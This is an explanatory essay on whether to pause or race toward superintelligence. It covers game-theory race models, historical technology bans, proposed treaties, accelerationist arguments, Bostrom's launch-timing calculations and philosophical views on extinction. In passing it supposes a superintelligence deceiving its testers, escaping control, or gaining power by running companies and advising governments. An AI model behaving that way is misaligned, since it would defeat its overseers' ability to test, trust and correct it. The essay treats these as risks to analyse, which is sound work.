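*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to pause or to race, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophic loss of control. The model allows this catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. If the countries think it would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they worry little about it, both race, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the country behind it races to catch up.

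Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because surveys and expert statements show growing fear of AI. But the leaders' own fears matter most, and Trump has made winning the race a priority. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to look closely at their choice of evidence, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

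*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation because both sides share it, so both race however bad the catastrophe would be. The simple game would give the same result if the risk were 20 per cent whatever the developers did, because neither could make itself safer by slowing down. The assumption that developers can't change the risk is hard to accept for the two or three leading ones, who probably affect it a lot, but it may describe how a smaller company sees its position.

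Some models have more than one stable outcome. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop their technology. They race when the danger is low, but at intermediate levels of danger either racing or holding back can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Diplomacy could make a difference in such a case, because neither side would have to act against its own interests to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too, which reduces the benefit of starting.

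China may not be racing to superintelligence, and if American leaders wrongly assume that it is, they could start such a race themselves. Rendall and colleagues find none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. However, Roussel and colleagues cite the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

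### Technologies that people have given up

The most successful global ban covers the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have now phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals. Like AI, the chemicals were profitable, and their harm crossed borders. But scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals for fridges and spray cans. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, though Keep the Future Human, an essay in favour of global limits, argues that AI tools of roughly human ability could provide most of what people want from it.

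The ban on biological weapons shows how hard a treaty can be to enforce. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a convention opened for signature in 1972 banned such weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI has the same problem, since permitted and forbidden research use the same chips and skills. Biological weapons were also easier to renounce because they can infect the attacker's own side. An uncontrollable superintelligence would also endanger the side that built it, but that danger would deter only governments that believed they couldn't control it.

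Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries have since banned cloning people. There is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample to determinism but point out that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country much advantage. They are right that this makes cloning different from AI, because a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up, whereas a company can sell a new AI model the day it is finished. Cloning also disgusted many people from the start. AI is making more people uneasy, but hundreds of millions use it anyway.

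Nuclear arms resemble AI most closely in the rivalry between states. The United States built the bomb within a few years of learning that it might be possible. Nine countries now have it, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 would have it by the 1970s. The world's stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Inspectors can help enforce limits because a bomb needs material that only large plants can produce. Advanced AI similarly needs specialised chips, which few companies can make. But a finished model is much harder to contain than a warhead, because anyone who steals a copy can make more.

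Maas identifies several conditions that helped people hold back in the past, including public aversion, control by a single institution, and a long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way. AI largely lacks these conditions. Many companies are developing it, and each version brings in money to pay for the next. Judging by the precedents, a permanent worldwide refusal looks unlikely, but there is more hope for delay, limits on the most dangerous kinds of system, and agreements between the few countries able to build such systems.

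### Attempts to stop or slow AI

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop training the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies carried on. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the statement, which has no legal force. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

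On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine reports in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

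The accord includes neither penalties nor a speed limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each company uses to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without a speed limit, lowers the chance only to about 54 per cent.

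Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a scenario, so these numbers aren't forecasts. The size of the benefit also depends on the assumption that safety research keeps progressing during the extra months. Still, the model gives a good reason why one company's restraint achieves so little, since its rivals slow down only part of the way. It also suggests that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead, but in reality they would publish late or withhold discoveries.

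In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

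Public Citizen and other non-profits also sued five companies in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI. The case is at an early stage. Even a complete victory would bind only those five companies, so developers abroad could carry on.

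Burnham wants governments to agree on principles first. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal. Its principles might help governments notice danger sooner, but would not by themselves stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

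Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, have drafted a treaty that would limit AI training. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty, which could last for decades. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

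### Objections to a halt

A halt that leaves out a capable country may only change which country wins the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might delay things by a couple of years. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that China has joined and both sides can check.

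Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can find large data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, using interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may work on, and some scientists would probably work on banned ones in secret. Existing models make enforcement harder, since a system that can lead AI research today could keep looking for better algorithms after the ban on large training runs began.

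Enforcement could also be dangerous. The treaty relies first on sanctions and export controls, but it allows members to disrupt a forbidden project if those fail. That might mean sabotage in a small country, but acting against a nuclear power could lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government taking that risk to stop what looks like harmless computing, though they think one might if a rival seemed close to a decisive advantage. They put more hope in joint safety research, which could help whoever builds superintelligence first even if every attempt at a ban fails.

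Whoever enforced a halt would have great power. A body that can inspect every data centre and forbid lines of research could protect its members' own projects or spy on their critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule but think the present course creates more. A race could also concentrate power, because its winner might control a superintelligence with no treaty to restrain it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. The treaty would at least divide power between rivals with reason to watch each other, though people in other countries would have little say.

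A long halt would also delay any medicines that superintelligence might discover, and people those medicines could have saved would die. And it would do little about gradual disempowerment. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing AI, so companies could continue to replace workers with the models they already have.

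## Why do accelerationists want to go faster?

Some accelerationists want AI sooner because, if superintelligence could cure most diseases, each day of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. They want people to be around to enjoy it. Others care more about the growth of intelligence than about who benefits, and one of the best-known expects nothing human to survive. So an accelerationist may or may not hope for machine succession.

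### Nick Land's runaway process

Nick Land, a philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single process that was escaping human control. In his account, companies make profits by using better machines, then spend the profits on machines that are better still. People started the process, but a company that puts human wishes ahead of growth loses ground to one that doesn't, so the process comes to serve its own expansion. Land wrote in the essay *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he didn't mean it as a warning.

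Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they want people to interrupt it. Land sees no reason to regret it, because he values the growth of intelligence more than the people who began it. His forecast is also more extreme than theirs. Governments have interrupted profitable technologies before, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Land gives little reason to think they could never do so again.

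### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The user was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded the computer chip company Extropic. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him, says Verdon started e/acc to counter people who spread distrust of technology and want to hold AI back.

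*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon published under the name Beff Jezos, bases its argument on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. In this theory, matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of it. Living things do this by feeding and reproducing, and intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Companies and states do it on a larger scale. Verdon concludes that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" by helping the process along. He has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expects intelligence to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

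The physics doesn't support so strong a claim. Verdon relies on a theorem that compares a process with its own reverse. If a process produces S units of entropy, a measure of disorder, it is e^S times as likely as the same process running backwards. For 10 units, that is about 22,000 times. The theorem explains why a burnt log doesn't turn back into wood, but not how fast logs burn or whether a planet will produce a civilisation. Thermodynamics also favours graphite over diamond at room temperature, but diamond changes into graphite far too slowly for anyone to notice.

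Even if physics did favour larger civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should help to build them. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what *is* can't establish what *ought* to be without a premise about values. A reader of Verdon's notes illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her body's nutrients back. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that gives the woman no reason to go untreated. People who want to slow AI down are also part of the universe, and physics alone can't show that Verdon is carrying out the universe's will while they are resisting it.

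Verdon could supply the missing premise by saying that more intelligence and consciousness would be good in themselves. That is a serious ethical view, but it needs a defence that thermodynamics doesn't provide. It also depends on the machines being conscious. Verdon dismisses the worry that they might not be, arguing that unconscious intelligences would lose out in competition, but he offers no evidence for this.

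Verdon's case for free markets doesn't depend on the physics. He argues that regulators understand the economy through simple models, so their rules often have effects they didn't foresee, whereas competing companies try many things and the successful ones grow. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If half of all companies (measured by size) grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 8 per cent, the average is 5 per cent and the variance is 0.03², or 0.0009. The average growth rate then rises by about 0.09 percentage points a year as the faster companies make up more of the economy. If every company grew by 5 per cent, the average wouldn't rise.

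This is a reasonable argument for letting people experiment when failures are small, but not when a single failure could kill everyone. Fitness in the theorem also means only growth. Hendrycks uses similar reasoning to argue that competition could favour AI systems that spread at people's expense.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen names Beff Jezos and Nick Land among the patron saints of techno-optimism. Unlike Land, he wants faster growth because it benefits people. Andreessen argues that technology raises productivity, which raises wages, lowers prices and frees people for more valuable work. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. He cites the Green Revolution, which introduced high-yielding crops to poor countries, as an answer to starvation.

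Marc Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI down will cost lives, because medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his claim that allowing deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". The article accuses him of attacking a straw man, since most of his opponents like technology too. The Genetic Literacy Project compares the manifesto to a catechism because it consists largely of statements beginning "We believe", with little evidence for them.

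Andreessen is right that delay can kill. Every year that a good drug spends in trials, some patients die whom it would have saved. But regulators require trials because some promising drugs turn out to be harmful, and people don't generally call the trials murder. A fair comparison has to count both the deaths that delay causes and the deaths it prevents.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would be worthwhile on a simple count of deaths if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen doesn't make this calculation, because he dismisses the risk of extinction altogether.

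### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen on 27 November 2023, according to the P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism*. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but makes an exception for superintelligence. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) repeats his fear that it could lead to doom or irreversible disempowerment if people build it the wrong way. He wants people to accelerate protective technologies more than those that can do harm. Protective technologies include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that engineers can prove is free of certain flaws.

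The "d" in d/acc also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Unchained reports that Buterin thinks accelerationists and their opponents both have too many plans that involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. Defensive technology appeals to him partly because people can use it to protect themselves without first agreeing on who should be in charge.

Defence is often hard to tell from attack, though. An AI system that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders unless the flaws are repaired first. Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, supports the idea but says it still lacks money and a reliable way to check which projects reduce harm. Better filters and safer software would also do little against a superintelligence that gained power legally, by running companies and advising governments.

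Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. ForkLog quotes his view that a world in which superintelligent machines obey people looks like "an incredibly unstable balance". According to Coinlive, he has proposed making the users, suppliers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and building the ability to impose a global "soft pause" into computer hardware. Authorities could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Although Buterin is an accelerationist, this proposal gives him more in common with Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to limit AI training, than with Andreessen.

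### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom has spent much of his career warning about extinction, but he has also made the most careful version of the argument that delay will lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, while everyone alive today will die of something even if nobody builds superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and dying soon of the disease.

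In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it went well, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, because 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

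(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The general condition also allows for the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

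If life after the launch were 60 years long and twice as good, for example, the limit would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to make a risk acceptable. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass the test, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42, but hardly anyone would approve of it. The simple version also counts every survivor as a success, including people living under permanent machine rule. A reader who thinks such a life would be worse than today's can lower q₁, which lowers the limit.

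### How long to wait

Superintelligence may become safer if people wait, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch it. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so a risk that starts at p₀ falls to p₀(1 − g)^t after t years. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would save no more expected years of life than would be lost to deaths during that year.

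With r = −ln(1 − g), that moment comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. With Bostrom's death rates, people should launch once it is down to about 19 per cent. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and no time at all if it starts at 15 per cent.

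The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
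| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Very slow progress in reducing the risk often favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, for example, the model without discounting favours launching at once. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the risk soon becomes small.

Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the further away it is. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today, so most of the extra 1,360 years hardly matter. This lowers the limit for launching now rather than never from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon.

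Bostrom also considers people who wouldn't value a life of 1,400 years 35 times as much as one of 40. Like most people, they would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. If people are moderately cautious in this way, the best delays are somewhat longer, but most are still under 15 years unless the risk is high and falling very slowly.

A simplification in Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everybody a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive won't die until they are old. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, an immediate launch is better in the model whenever the risk is below 19 per cent. With the real death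 rate for the coming year, that threshold drops to about 6 per cent.

### Fast, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, and much more slowly after that. He concludes that the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before putting it fully to use.

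Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20 per cent today, and safety research lowers it by 10 per cent a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause between AGI's arrival and its launch lasts just under four months, and the risk at launch is about 8 per cent. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan would be to build it and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. People would get superintelligence four years sooner but face a risk of about 10 per cent.

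Researchers learn a lot by testing a finished system, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5. But a superintelligence might deceive its testers, who would then learn much less in the months after its arrival than Bostrom hopes.

The plan also depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks a pause is safest when the leading developer uses up its own lead, but he puts current leads at a few months. A company three months ahead of its rivals can't pause for 1.3 years and stay in front unless they pause too, and if it hurried towards AGI, they would probably hurry as well. Pausing early is also risky, because people might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered more.

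Better medicine could weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without it. Ordinary AI might help medicine achieve this. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, even though it is the most obvious other way to save the same lives.

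### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion when he counted future people. *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many lives a spacefaring civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. Assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

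Bostrom argues that this is an overwhelming argument for safety rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction would waste all of it. If a civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add an average of ten million years, and he concludes that cutting existential risk by that much would justify a delay of over ten million years.

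The same forecast can lead to very different advice, depending on whose lives count. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's timing model, which takes the person-affecting view, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. Waiting another 40 years would lower the risk to about 0.3 per cent, but most people alive today would be dead by then, so on the person-affecting view the wait is too long. On the impersonal view, 40 years is a trivial delay because it adds more than 18 percentage points to the chance of a future that could last for billions of years.

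The impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever, because a civilisation that never built advanced technology would lose most of that future too. Other dangers also add up during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Developers who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

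Bostrom didn't change his mind between the two papers. *Astronomical Waste* already says that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people need advanced technology to arrive before they die. The 2026 paper works out that case in detail and leaves the impersonal case for later.

### Preferences and consent

Häggström objects to that choice because he, like many living people, cares about future generations, and Bostrom's model gives that concern no weight. Bostrom does discuss people who care about each other, but he expects the effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only people who are already alive.

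He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would reject even 1 per cent and find the question absurd. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. Another commenter replies that people show little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning fossil fuels. But people who care only a little about the distant future can still care a lot about whether humanity survives.

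Häggström's most important objection is about consent. A surgeon may not operate on a whole ward against the patients' will, even if the operation would lengthen their lives on average. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. People dying of incurable diseases never consented to a delay either, but most people distinguish between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to rescue them from an old one, and a surgeon needs permission only for the first.

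Bostrom concedes much of this. He says in the same comments that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", only that it may be one part of a more complicated view. The paper leaves out the interests of digital minds and future generations, and he writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also says that working out what would benefit people is separate from deciding who should choose. Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for how others will use the paper, and he worries that Amodei will read it as encouragement.

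Even voters who cared only about their own lifespans might reject a launch that raised the average lifespan. Suppose the risk of launching falls by 10 per cent a year. An 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year would gain from launching now if the risk was below about 48 per cent. A 30-year-old with a 0.15 per cent chance of dying would gain only if the risk was below 1 per cent, and about half the people in the world are under 30.

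## Would the end of humanity be bad in itself?

Everyone alive today will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and many will die early or in pain. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference extinction makes seems to be whether other people outlive them. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, even setting aside whether machines could take humanity's place.

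### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 7.9 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. But those 80 million could rebuild civilisation if they survived. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If a billion years of civilisation were a single day, the first 5,000 years would take less than half a second. At today's rate of 130 million births a year, another 130 quadrillion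 people would be born over a billion years.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, most of which would lie in the future. The second group cares little about the sum but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and can expect the highest achievements to come later.

Both groups must assume that the survivors would recover and that the risk of extinction would then fall low enough for their descendants to last, which Thorstad doubts. The utilitarians must also assume that future lives would be good on balance and that a happy life that never begins is a loss.

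The last assumption is the hardest to defend. If extra happy lives always make the world better, an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought we should reject any principle that implies it, including the utilitarian one. He considered putting a ceiling on the value of extra happiness in any one period. Adding people to a crowded century would then do little good, but an empty century would still be a great loss. But this view puts no ceiling on the badness of suffering, so in a large enough population the misery of an unlucky few would outweigh everything good. Parfit rejected this view too, and admitted that he hadn't found a theory that worked.

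Owen Clifton, in a paper summarised by Queen's University, objects that the utilitarian account can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not. A dystopia could contain more happiness if enough people lived in it. The objection doesn't affect Parfit's second group, who could say that a dystopia has little of what they value.

Most people don't share Parfit's ranking. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put versions of his question to the public. In one version, the smaller catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people, and according to the British Psychological Society, less than a quarter of those asked thought the step from there to extinction was the larger one. More people ranked the outcomes as Parfit did when the question was about an animal species, or when the human catastrophe involved less direct harm. People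 seem to answer mainly on the basis of the immediate deaths, so a case without such deaths is a better test of what they think about extinction.

### A painless, voluntary end

Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children. The last people live long, comfortable lives, with enough stored food and reliable equipment to see them through old age. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses a case like this to remove the violence, frustrated wishes and lack of consent that usually accompany extinction. Because nobody has died early, anything that still seems bad about the outcome must come from the loss of the species.

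Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, imagined a pill that makes everyone alive happier but also infertile. In the version in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025), the pill raises each living person's wellbeing from 8 to 10, but many future people, who would each have had a wellbeing of 10, never exist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse. Since nobody alive loses anything, he concludes that it must be worse because of the people who never get to live.

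Melinda Roberts agrees that possible people matter, but argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it ever exists in that outcome. A child born with an avoidable illness suffers such a loss, but a child who is never conceived does not. Her view fits the common belief that parents must treat their children well but needn't have any. It also means that, all else being equal, the end of humanity makes the world neither better nor worse. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge philosophers who take for granted that nobody can harm a merely possible person.

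Roberts asks whether someone could make up for mistreating a child by having twenty happy children. Hardly anyone would say yes, which is a problem for the view that only total happiness matters. But mistreating a child may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the total, so the example doesn't prove that extra happy lives have no value.

McMahan's case of a distant planet poses a problem for her view. Settling the planet would create a great many people with a wellbeing of 10 and a much smaller number with −10. If misery counts against creating people and happiness never counts in favour, even one miserable settler among a million happy ones makes settlement a change for the worse. The same reasoning applies to the Earth, where some future people are bound to be miserable. Roberts replies that settling the planet is still permissible, because each possible settler would have a good chance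 of a good life. But she accepts that the settled planet is a worse outcome than the empty one. So unless the living gain enough from having descendants, her view implies that extinction is the better outcome, even though it started out neutral about extinction.

McMahan acknowledges that if the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. A weak reason could become a powerful one when multiplied by 130 quadrillion people, but only if such reasons add up across people who never exist, and Roberts denies that they do.

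### Scheffler on the people who come after us

In *The Afterlife* (2012), Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people on Earth after one's own death. He asks people to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, nobody dies early, but the whole species has become infertile.

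Scheffler conjectures that people in either situation would stop valuing much of what they do. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, gives research in science, technology and medicine as examples. People would have little reason to work on a cure for cancer that is fifty years away if there will be no patients to treat. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* adds that people might lose interest even in simple pleasures that don't depend on the future. Yet everybody knows that they will die, and most people carry on quite happily. Scheffler argues that, in this respect, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

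According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), people feel dismay at the doomsday scenario without working out its consequences. Scheffler also infers from this that valuing anything partly means wanting it to last. If he is right, the comfortable last generation in the voluntary case might find its final decades much emptier than it expected.

This is a prediction about how people would feel, and some might adapt, as many people with a terminal illness do. Even if the prediction is correct, the dismay depends on people knowing what is coming, and nobody would feel it if everyone died tonight without warning. Humanity will also end eventually, so postponing extinction may only pass the dismay on to a later generation. Scheffler gives people alive now a strong reason to care about the generations that follow, but he doesn't show that the world would be worse without any people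 in it.

### Frick on preserving humanity

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick tries to explain why human extinction would be a loss without adding up lives. He proposes that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth having for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but needn't want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, people could have a reason to keep humanity going without any couple having a duty to have a child.

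Frick's proposal would explain why Parfit's second war is so much worse than the first, since the first leaves 80 million survivors, enough to keep humanity in existence. It would also explain what is bad about the voluntary end, in which something valuable disappears even though nobody suffers.

A sceptic can doubt that humanity has any value beyond that of the people in it. And if humanity had value however people lived, there would be some reason to prolong the species even if every future life were wretched. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) distinguishes unconditional value from value that depends on a further condition, and argues that many conditional views avoid recent objections to unconditional ones. If the condition were that people's lives are good, humanity's value would give no reason to prolong the species in a wretched future. But philosophers would still have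 to say how good the lives must be, and why the species adds any value to them.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Some philosophers think it would be better if humanity died out. *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) defines antinatalism as the view that reproduction has negative value. The view's best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar. His main argument, set out in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), compares a person's existence with the same person never existing.

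| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

In the first row, never existing is better. In the second, according to Benatar, it is no worse, because nobody is there to miss the pleasure. He concludes that never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is always a harm, even if the life is long and delightful and its only pain is a single pinprick.

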